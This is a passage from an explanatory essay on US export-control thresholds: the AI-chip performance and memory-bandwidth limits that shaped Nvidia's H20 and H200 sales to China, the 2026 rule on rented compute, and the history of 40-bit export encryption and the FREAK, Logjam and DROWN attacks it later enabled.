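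Within days, The Straits Times reported in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. The newspaper's sources expected Chinese designers to fall back mostly on 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the rule threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

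A television chip with 5 billion transistors cannot train a frontier model, and before November the foundry could have shown this by estimating the transistor count. BIS gave up this way of separating harmless chips from dangerous ones because it no longer trusted the count when certain customers supplied the design. It had made a similar choice with thermal cameras, where a low frame rate does not exempt a sale from control if the seller knows that the buyer is military.

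### Memory cells

BIS has also redefined a measure for memory chips. In 2022 it began restricting sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It counted DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, as advanced if its half-pitch was 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch, a measure of feature size, is half the distance between repeating lines in the circuit.

Feature size is a proxy for how much memory fits on a chip, which also depends on the layout of the memory cells. A conventional DRAM cell, which stores one bit, covers about six times the square of the half-pitch. At the 18-nanometre threshold, that is 6 × 18 × 18, or 1,944 square nanometres. A more compact layout covers only four times the square, so a cell with a half-pitch of 20 nanometres would take up 1,600 square nanometres. A factory making these cells would be outside the control, although it would fit more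 memory into the same area than a factory making conventional cells at the threshold.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced feature size with cell area and memory density as the measures for DRAM. A chip now counted as advanced if its cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The cell-area limit is the old threshold in new units, since 1,944 square nanometres is about 0.0019 square micrometres. BIS thus kept the control at the same level for conventional cells while removing the advantage of a more compact layout.

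The new definition still does not distinguish memory for AI chips from memory for laptops. Manufacturers build both from similar cells, so a factory that makes only ordinary memory for phones and computers loses access to equipment if its cells are small enough.

### Adding up processors

An older redefinition concerned whole computers. In 2006 BIS replaced its measure of computing power, called composite theoretical performance, with adjusted peak performance (APP). To calculate APP, an exporter takes each processor's peak speed on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

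APP = (weight × speed of processor 1) + (weight × speed of processor 2) + ...

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors get the higher weight because they tend to reach more of their theoretical speed on scientific problems. A computer with 1,000 non-vector processors, each capable of 0.01 trillion operations per second, has an APP of 3, while a vector machine with the same total speed has an APP of 9.

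APP made it easier for exporters to sell large numbers of ordinary processors, but these kept getting faster, and a fixed threshold would soon have covered common business servers. BIS began with a threshold of 0.75. In comments on the 2022 chip rule, one commenter put the threshold at 29, soon to rise to 70.

The same commenter asked how this threshold fitted with the one for AI chips. BIS answered that APP describes the combined performance of many chips, while TPP applies to one. The two measures also count different kinds of arithmetic. An H800 card is so slow at 64 bits that it adds only 0.72 to a computer's APP, even with the higher weight. A computer would need about 40 of them to reach an APP of 29, although a single card is far above the TPP threshold.

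## Checking what the new measure leaves out: the H20, memory bandwidth and rented chips

The 2023 tests for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density (PD) measure how fast a chip calculates and how much silicon it uses to do so. They don't cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from and writes to its memory, and BIS had just dropped the test for links between chips. Within about three weeks, Nvidia had products that used both gaps. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who had "thought the US locked down every single loophole conceivable", reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that the company already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2.

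### Three chips at three edges of the rule

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. The chip uses the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimetres, so its PD is about 2.9. A TPP of 2,400 or a PD of 3.2 would have put it in the middle tier, where the seller must notify BIS before selling to China.

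The other two chips sit against different edges of the same rule:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | PD | Threshold it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | PD of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The L2 is dense enough for the middle tier, but its TPP is under the floor of 1,600, where density stops mattering.

The H20 also shows a weakness in how BIS counts area. Nvidia makes it by switching off or slowing most of the H100's processing, but the idle silicon still counts towards the die area. At the H100's density, the circuits for the H20's TPP of 2,368 would fit on roughly 122 square millimetres. A chip that size would have a PD above 19 and fall in the top tier. Because Nvidia sells the same processing on a die nearly seven times as large, the H20 needs no notification.

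Nvidia did something similar with a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285. The exemption for consumer chips ends at 4,800. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D in China, with about 11 per cent less processing power and a TPP of about 4,708. PD doesn't matter for a consumer card below 4,800, so this cut was enough to qualify for the exemption, and Nvidia kept the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory and its memory bandwidth.

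### What Nvidia kept and what it improved

The H20 is much slower than the H800, the chip it replaced in China, but in other respects it is better.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |

Once BIS dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia could restore the links to full speed. Nvidia also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. A chipmaker that has cut processing power as far as the rule requires can still make the chip more valuable by improving features the rule doesn't measure.

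### Why a model's speed depends on memory

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip uses nearly all the model's parameters, or weights, unless the model is a mixture of experts like V3. The weights are far too large for the caches on the die, so the chip reads them from its main memory again for every token.

A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds and the chip can make at most 48 passes per second. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can make at most 57.

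The arithmetic for one pass is small by comparison. Each weight requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 0.14 trillion. Even the H20 does these in half a millisecond and is idle about 97 per cent of the time while data arrives from memory, so the processing capacity that Nvidia removed would mostly have been idle too.

On these figures the H20 is 19 per cent faster than the H100. Patel and colleagues put the advantage at over 20 per cent for running language models. They published before mass production began, so their figure can't come from use in data centres, but it is close to what the memory specifications imply.

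The advantage depends on how many people the chip serves at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them for a whole batch of conversations. The reading time stays the same, while the arithmetic grows with each conversation. These are the ceilings for the same model, in tokens per second for all users together:

| Conversations at once | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
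| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 |

The H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 simultaneous conversations, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The H20 is also slow at reading prompts, because a chip processes all of a prompt's tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic at once. The H20 takes nearly a second to read a 2,000-token prompt, while the H100 takes about a seventh of a second.

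The table leaves out the working memory that each conversation needs, which the chip must also store and read. Long conversations therefore help the H20 relative to the H100, because the H20 has 26 gigabytes free after loading this model and the H100 has 10. A company that runs long conversations for a few users at a time would prefer the H20, while one that runs hundreds of short conversations at once would prefer the H100, though it might not be able to buy one.

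Training, by contrast, depends mainly on processing speed, because each step pushes many thousands of tokens through the weights at once. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed. At the same efficiency, DeepSeek's 57-day training run for V3 would have taken about 380 days on as many H20s, although their faster links might have shortened that somewhat.

So the 2023 thresholds restrained training much more than the 2022 ones had, but they did little to restrain running models. The two activities overlap because developers now do part of their training by having a model write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones. The H20 is well suited to generating those attempts. In its 2026 rule on rented chips, BIS states a concern about both activities, describing the danger as computing power that companies can use to "train and run" advanced models.

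In December 2024, BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, with an exception for memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese firm therefore could not buy the memory stacks alone, but it could still buy them attached to an H20.

### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia, through an is-informed letter, that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The published TPP and PD thresholds did not change. Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

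Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. It later recorded $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. The loss was so large partly because Nvidia had designed the H20 for a single country. Customers elsewhere could buy an H100 and had little reason to buy the slower H20. The maker of any sub-threshold product risks a similar loss, because the regulator can move the threshold in a day, when months of production may already be under way.

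A designer can't tell the exact limit from a letter that refers to "the H20's bandwidth", but the Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers of three specific triggers: 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of link bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. Without the third, a chip just under both of the other limits could total almost 2,500 GB/s.

By August, according to Reuters, Nvidia was preparing another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That was 2 GB/s below the threshold BIS had added about four months earlier. But the new threshold limited performance more than the previous one had. On the 70-gigabyte model, the RTX 6000D could make at most 20 passes per second, about a third of the H20's ceiling.

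The government meanwhile reversed its position on the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The licence requirement remained, but the government was now expected to approve applications rather than deny them. The chip's performance had not changed since April, so the reversal can't have rested on any new finding about what it could do.

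### A limit fitted to products on sale

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their "total DRAM bandwidth", which includes high-bandwidth memory, is below 6,500 GB/s. The seller still needs a licence.

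BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The makers' specifications show how the limits fit them:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| **Limit for case-by-case review** | **21,000** | **6,500** |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

AMD's MI325X is 0.4 per cent below the first limit and 8 per cent below the second. The H200 is about a quarter below both, so officials appear to have based the limits on the MI325X. Next-generation chips such as the B200 are well above both limits. BIS gives no technical reason for choosing 21,000 or 6,500, and its summary describes the eligible chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", along with less advanced ones. This strongly suggests that officials chose the products first and then wrote limits to fit them.

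BIS set the 2022 and 2023 thresholds at or just under the A100's figures to catch it, and set the 2026 limits just over the MI325X's to let it through. Both times it chose the numbers to fit particular products, so they are not estimates of where the danger begins. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H800, which BIS put under a presumption of denial in 2023, and nearly seven times that of the H20.

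Politics explains the change better than engineering does. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, traces it to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

The January rule is still better structured than its predecessors. A chip loses the lighter review if it reaches either limit, so a maker gains nothing by cutting only one property. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the figures in the manufacturer's brochure.

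BIS also capped the combined TPP of each chip exported to China at half the combined TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China has no American customers, so its cap is zero. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant has to explain any change to its specifications since launch. These conditions leave little room for another H20, whatever its performance.

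The new measure also has gaps. It counts only DRAM, but some chips hold a model's weights in SRAM, the faster memory on the die itself. Groq, an American chip designer, rates the SRAM bandwidth of its first chip at 80,000 GB/s, and none of that counts. Each chip has so little SRAM, however, that the 70-gigabyte model would need about 300 of them. The definition also excludes memory that a chip reaches over an interconnect, provided the maker counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it, so a designer could in principle move memory traffic from the limited category to the unlimited one. Officials would see the figure and could refuse the licence, so this gap matters less than it would if the rule were an automatic cutoff.

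### The chips in Hong Kong

Under the January policy, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not call the halt permanent.

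Beijing's own policy is probably part of the explanation. The Chinese government wants to depend less on American technology and has restricted imports of the H200. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, but some 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the stored chips have already reached China.

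Chinese authorities had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia won a reprieve for the chip in the summer of 2025, but reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October. Recent sales figures are therefore an uncertain guide to the American thresholds, because low sales may mean only that China's government did not want the chips.

### Chips that never cross the border

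These rules all applied to exporting chips, but a Chinese company could instead rent time on chips in another country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. A renter therefore did not need an H20 and could use the full-speed chips that the thresholds kept out of China.

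TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how one supplier, Megaspeed, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping these arrangements after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to them.

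The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on 19 November, and said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". A few days later the department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026), Shilov thought the listing might still leave an opening for weaker chips.

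Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. This applies wherever the data centre is, and even if the operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Officials review applications case by case. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

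BIS's summary of the rule doesn't put a number on "significant", but the law firms Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein both give the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay within the limit and 758 exceed it. In practice, the limit is 94 eight-chip servers.

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. But aggregate TPP measures how fast a cluster calculates, and a developer with a slower cluster can train for longer. If training took as many chip-hours as V3 did on H800s, it would take about 153 days on 757 H200s, so a developer could train a model like V3 in five months without anyone needing a licence under this provision. The developer could not keep pace with an American laboratory that way, and BIS may intend only to ensure that.

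The threshold also does not count memory bandwidth, which had led to the H20 letter and which BIS had used in January. An H100 and an H200 count the same towards the 12 million, although the H200 has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that rents chips to run a model should choose those with the most memory bandwidth per unit of TPP. The H20 is better than either on this measure, with a ratio more than five times that of the H200.

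The H20 may not count toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster says the new control mainly covers items in entry 3A090 and its counterpart for whole computers, 4A090. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside 3A090, and the April 2025 letter did not change the entry. On that reading, a data centre in a third country could rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without approaching the threshold. If BIS did count them, the limit would be 5,067 H20s.

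### Splitting the use across sites

A limit on aggregate TPP gives customers a reason to divide their orders, and BIS anticipated the simplest way of doing so. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. An operator that runs two sites in Japan as one cloud and rents out 500 H200s at each to Chinese customers therefore exceeds the limit, with a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

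Suppose instead that a Chinese company rents 500 H200s from one operator in Tokyo and another 500 from an unrelated operator in Osaka. Each site is at 7.9 million, and the two aren't connected. Whether this helps the company depends on the work. If it wants to run a model, it loses almost nothing, because it can put a copy at each site and send half its users to each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 70-gigabyte model fits on one chip.

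To train one model across both sites, the chips would have to exchange results over a connection far slower than the one inside a data centre. This is difficult but not impossible, since researchers have developed methods that exchange results less often. If the customer connected the sites this way, BIS might well treat them as linked, because the definition includes digital links. But the licence requirement depends on what the operators know, and they might not know about the connection. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on who owns a customer, but ownership records don't show what the customer rents elsewhere.

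The law firms' accounts also differ on how to count use by several customers. Morrison Foerster describes computing provided to "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries, which suggests that an operator must add all its Chinese customers together. Wiley Rein describes computing provided to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer, one data centre could rent 757 H200s to each of ten Chinese firms, or 7,570 in all, and a corporate group might try to rent through several subsidiaries. The summaries differ by only a few words, and the regulation may settle the question, but an operator needs the answer before it can calculate its total. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

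Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop, but the market seems to have reacted sooner. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of figures from the research firm of that name, puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. The firm expects that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them on chips abroad. That would make sense, because running a model is the work they can most easily divide among sites that each stay below 12 million.

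## Limiting strength: 40-bit export encryption and what it left behind

The threshold on rented chips is only weeks old, and nobody yet knows its lasting effects, but export limits on encryption have a much longer history. In 1992 the US government began giving quick export approval to programs that encrypted messages with a 40-bit key, and software firms spent much of the decade designing products to meet that limit. This became known as export-grade encryption, and some of it was still running on web servers in 2016.

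The export controls were based on key length. The US government feared that foreigners would send messages that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not read. Weakened encryption is unusual among sub-threshold products because anyone with enough computers can read the messages it is meant to protect, whereas a slowed-down chip is worse for its buyer but gives no one else an advantage.

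### What one more bit is worth

A key is the secret number that a program uses to scramble and unscramble a message. Unless the cipher has a flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys one by one until the message makes sense. Each added bit doubles the number of keys to try, because every existing key can now end in either a 0 or a 1.

A 40-bit key can take 2⁴⁰ values, or about 1.1 trillion. A Berkeley graduate student used about 250 idle workstations to search 100 billion keys an hour (Goldberg, 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*).

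| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all at 100 billion an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 2.6 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 21,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4 × 10²³ years |

On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search, so the expected times are half of these. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as much work as searching all 40-bit keys. At 128 bits, a full search would take about 28 trillion times the age of the universe.

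Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, point out that encrypting with 128 bits typically takes little more computing than encrypting with 40. A firm that shortened its keys therefore saved no money on the product and gave up the protection only to get export approval.

They also apply the rule of thumb that computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months, so any key loses about one bit of protection in that time. As chips improve, a fixed chip threshold covers more products, and the encryption that a fixed key-length threshold permits becomes easier to break every year.

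### The 1992 arrangement

The government had until then treated most cryptography as a munition. An exporter usually needed a State Department licence that named the customer, and a company selling boxed software through shops couldn't name its customers. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the change to an agreement of 17 July 1992 between the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) instead describes a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, which owned the two approved ciphers, RC2 and RC4.

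The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of cryptography policy that Congress had ordered, sets out the main conditions for mass-market software:

- The program encrypts with RC2 or RC4, using a 40-bit key.
- It never puts the same data through both ciphers, since double encryption could make the search harder.
- Neither the user nor another program can alter the encryption or the way it handles keys.
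- It exchanges keys using a public key of at most 512 bits, a conventional key of at most 64 bits, or both.

A product that met these conditions moved automatically from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, where the government reviewed it once instead of at every sale.

The 512-bit limit concerns keys for RSA, a public-key system that lets two computers agree on the secret key they need for RC4. A server publishes a very large number that is the product of two primes, and the browser uses it to encrypt a new secret key. Anyone who can find the two primes can recover that secret key. Factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible value, so RSA keys have to be much longer than RC4 keys to give the same protection. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit conventional key with an RSA key of roughly 650 bits.

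The arrangement was formally a fast track, and firms could still apply to export something stronger, but in practice it worked as a ceiling. Eric Rescorla, a security consultant who posted as EKR, recalled in *Netscape Wants MS to Weaken IE's SSL/RSA Handshake for Export* (1998) that everyone understood, though no official said so, that a product had to come close to 512 and 40 bits to get approval at all. Exceptions allowed encryption of any strength in banking products and, in effect, in products that only checked identities or detected tampering.

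The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought political compromise was the most likely explanation. Estimates of the strength of 40-bit encryption in 1992 varied considerably. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported that a computer doing 100 million instructions per second would need a year to break one message, while Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer would need about a month. An executive at NeXT told Garfinkel that a few hundred of the company's workstations could do it in a day.

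After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council identified two reasons the government wanted a limit. Officials hoped to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they expected to happen eventually, and to stay involved in the commercial market, since vendors seeking approval had to show them their products. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, explain why allowing even 40 bits was a real concession. Interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. If few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the equipment can record them all. If many people encrypt, even weakly, the recordings fill the interceptor's disks before anyone knows which ones matter.

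### How firms built to it

Netscape made two editions of Navigator, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. The boxed edition, sold in the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit RC4. Netscape limited the other to 40 bits because foreigners could download it from the internet. Americans also found downloading easier than going to a shop, and the National Research Council reports that the weak edition became much more common than the strong one in the United States. The export limit therefore reduced security for Americans, even though it did not apply to domestic sales. Other firms made only one edition, because about half their sales were abroad and supporting two versions cost far more than writing them.

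Netscape's engineers also had to make SSL, the protocol that protects connections to websites, comply with the 512-bit limit. According to Rescorla, an early exportable Netscape browser accepted 1,024-bit RSA keys, perhaps because the NSA had missed it, and competitors then had to accept them too or explain to customers why their software didn't work. The next version of the protocol, SSLv3, let a server keep a permanent 1,024-bit key to prove its identity and create a temporary 512-bit key to exchange secrets with export browsers, an arrangement that caused a lot of trouble in 2015.

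Lotus found a stranger solution for Notes, its office messaging system. Kaufman (1996), in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, explains how the international edition worked:

1. The program picks a random 64-bit key for the message.
2. It encrypts 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government, and attaches the result to the message.
3. The recipient's program recalculates this attachment, and refuses to decrypt the message if it is missing or wrong.

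An ordinary attacker had to search all 64 bits. The US government could unlock 24 of them with its private key and search only the other 40, which is about 17 million times less work. At Goldberg's speed, the government's search would take 11 hours instead of 21,000 years.

The North American edition used the same 64-bit keys without the attachment. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, called the scheme a "pragmatic short-term solution" in the announcement reposted as *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996), and continued to argue against the export rules. In IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996), he says customers had warned that without better security Lotus "could no longer call it a secure system".

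The key in Notes was effectively either 64 or 40 bits long, depending on who was trying to read the message.

Quicrypt, a small file-encryption program, raises a similar problem for a different reason. Johnson (1997), who wrote the program, recounts in *40-bit rc2/4* that the NSA let him export it with a random 32-bit key for each session, "not one bit more". Judged by key length alone, that is 256 times weaker than the 40 bits allowed for RC4. Johnson nevertheless considered the two roughly equal, because Quicrypt's cipher took slightly longer than RC4 to set up for each trial key and the NSA had probably not built special hardware to attack it. The file format also produced many false alarms for an attacker to check, and cracking one message did not help with the next.

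The work in a search is the number of keys multiplied by the work of testing each one. If testing a key takes 256 times as long, a 32-bit key is as strong as a 40-bit one, because 2⁸ is 256. Blaze and colleagues thought that differences in set-up could be worth up to about eight bits, which would just account for the difference. Johnson's reasons don't obviously add up to a factor of 256, though, and the NSA may have wanted a margin against a cipher it knew less well. Either way, the officials were not applying the published number. The 1992 rule had no formula like total processing performance for comparing different ciphers, so the NSA adjusted the limit case by case and in private, and Johnson learned his only by applying.

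### Breaking 40 bits in public

From 1995, students and volunteers showed how little work it took to break a 40-bit key. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* covers most of their searches.

| Date | Key length | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
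| Around January 1996 | 40 bits | one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| February 1997 | 48 bits | 3,500 to 5,000 computers | 13 days |
| Mid-1997 | 56 bits | up to 14,000 computers in a day | about 90 days |

Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, made the first of these breaks by finding the key to a test message sent to Netscape's order form, though another group had found the same key about two hours earlier. Goldberg found his key in 1997 on the day RSA Data Security opened a contest to break such keys, after trying about a third of the possibilities. The contest's 48-bit key was broken on 10 February, according to the company's announcement in Farber (1997), *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data*.

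Netscape reasonably replied, in Newsbytes (1995), that Doligez had needed eight days and about $10,000 worth of computing to read a single message, and that the next message would take just as long. A thief has cheaper ways to get a credit card number. Doligez agreed that there were almost no technical implications, since specialists already knew the search was possible.

But Netscape's cost estimate assumed ordinary workstations, which are poorly suited to the attack. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average. If the card ran constantly for three years, each key would cost eight cents. Clayton thinks their figures for these chips are optimistic by a couple of bits, or about a factor of four. That would raise the cost to about 32 cents per key, which is still low enough to make even fairly dull mail worth reading.

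### Raising the limit, then dropping it

Besides the weakness of the keys, critics pointed out that strong encryption was already available abroad. A security company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Major foreign powers, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read, used their own ciphers. Meanwhile, American vendors lost sales. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) cites a 1998 projection of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, though such a wide range suggests a good deal of guesswork.

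The National Research Council thought both sides were partly right. It concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption because American products dominated the market and few foreign firms offered ordinary software with encryption built in. Many of the foreign products on the critics' list were also badly designed; one British program accepted a single-character password. Even Kaufman, defending a product he would have preferred not to weaken, conceded that the controls had worked by one measure, since most of the world's communications were still unencrypted. The Council nonetheless judged that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export.

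The government moved in steps:

- **Late 1996:** The White House transferred most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. For two years, firms could export products with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys.
- **September 1998:** It dropped that promise. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* gives the new limits as 56 bits for conventional keys and 1,024 for public keys, after a single technical review.
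- **Later in 1998:** The Wassenaar states agreed to leave mass-market products of up to 64 bits uncontrolled.
- **January 2000:** New rules allowed the export of encryption of any key length to most non-government users, again after a review.

When the government raised the export limit to 56 bits in 1998, keys of that length could already be broken, and customers were asking for 128 bits. Two months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a non-profit digital rights group, had used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

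Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the final retreat. Online commerce created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Programmers around the world were sharing software whose code anyone could copy and strengthen, so there was often no manufacturer to regulate. The military wanted to buy commercial software that was secure enough for its own use. Congress was also close to acting, as a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to lift the limits. The administration kept control of the regulations by changing them itself.

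The government also kept much of the control it wanted. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the agency now called BIS, lists the remaining elements as review before sale, reporting after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern. The rules now depended more on the buyer and the type of product than on key length, and equipment that protects whole communications networks did not get the easier treatment.

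### Export keys after the export rules

After January 2000, American firms had little reason to ship 40-bit or 512-bit encryption. But browsers and servers already contained the code for it, and vendors and administrators left it switched on because it did no visible harm and old customers might still need it.

In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and the IMDEA Software Institute announced an attack called FREAK, which used the temporary 512-bit keys from SSLv3. In outline, an attacker intercepts a modern browser's request for a strong connection and changes it to a request for export-grade RSA, and the server sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject a key it didn't request, but a bug in several widely used browsers made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key and reads the traffic.

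The first public factorisation of a 512-bit number of this kind, in 1999, took months and nearly 300 computers. By 2015 anyone could factor one in hours on about $100 worth of rented machines. Many servers also saved time by reusing one "temporary" key until the next restart, so a single factorisation could expose many connections. Scans at the time of the announcement found that about a quarter of all servers offering secure web connections would still hand out export-grade RSA keys.

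In May 2015, David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, an attack that forced a similar downgrade in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key that also had a 512-bit export version. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself rather than in a browser. Most of the affected servers used the same few prime numbers, so an attacker could spend about a week preparing for one prime and then break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular secure websites accepted the weak version.

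The DROWN attack of March 2016 was worse because it didn't require the victim's browser to use weak encryption. Nimrod Aviram and colleagues recorded ordinary modern connections, then sent altered copies of the encrypted secrets to any server that had the same RSA key and still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995. That server replied using 40-bit export encryption. By searching the 40-bit keys, the researchers learned a little about the original secret from each reply, until they could recover it and decrypt one of the recorded connections. The computation took less than eight hours and cost about $440. Roughly a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable, many of them only because they shared a key with an old mail server.

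Kehl and colleagues, writing between Logjam and DROWN, slightly overstate the case when they call such vulnerabilities "a direct result" of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades, because programmers wrote the bugs and administrators left a discredited protocol running for two decades. But attackers could downgrade connections to export-grade encryption only because the export rules had brought it into existence. A country that stops importing H20s will eventually throw away the ones it has, whereas old software protocols can stay in use indefinitely because each side keeps supporting them in case the other side needs them.

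### Keys shorter than their label

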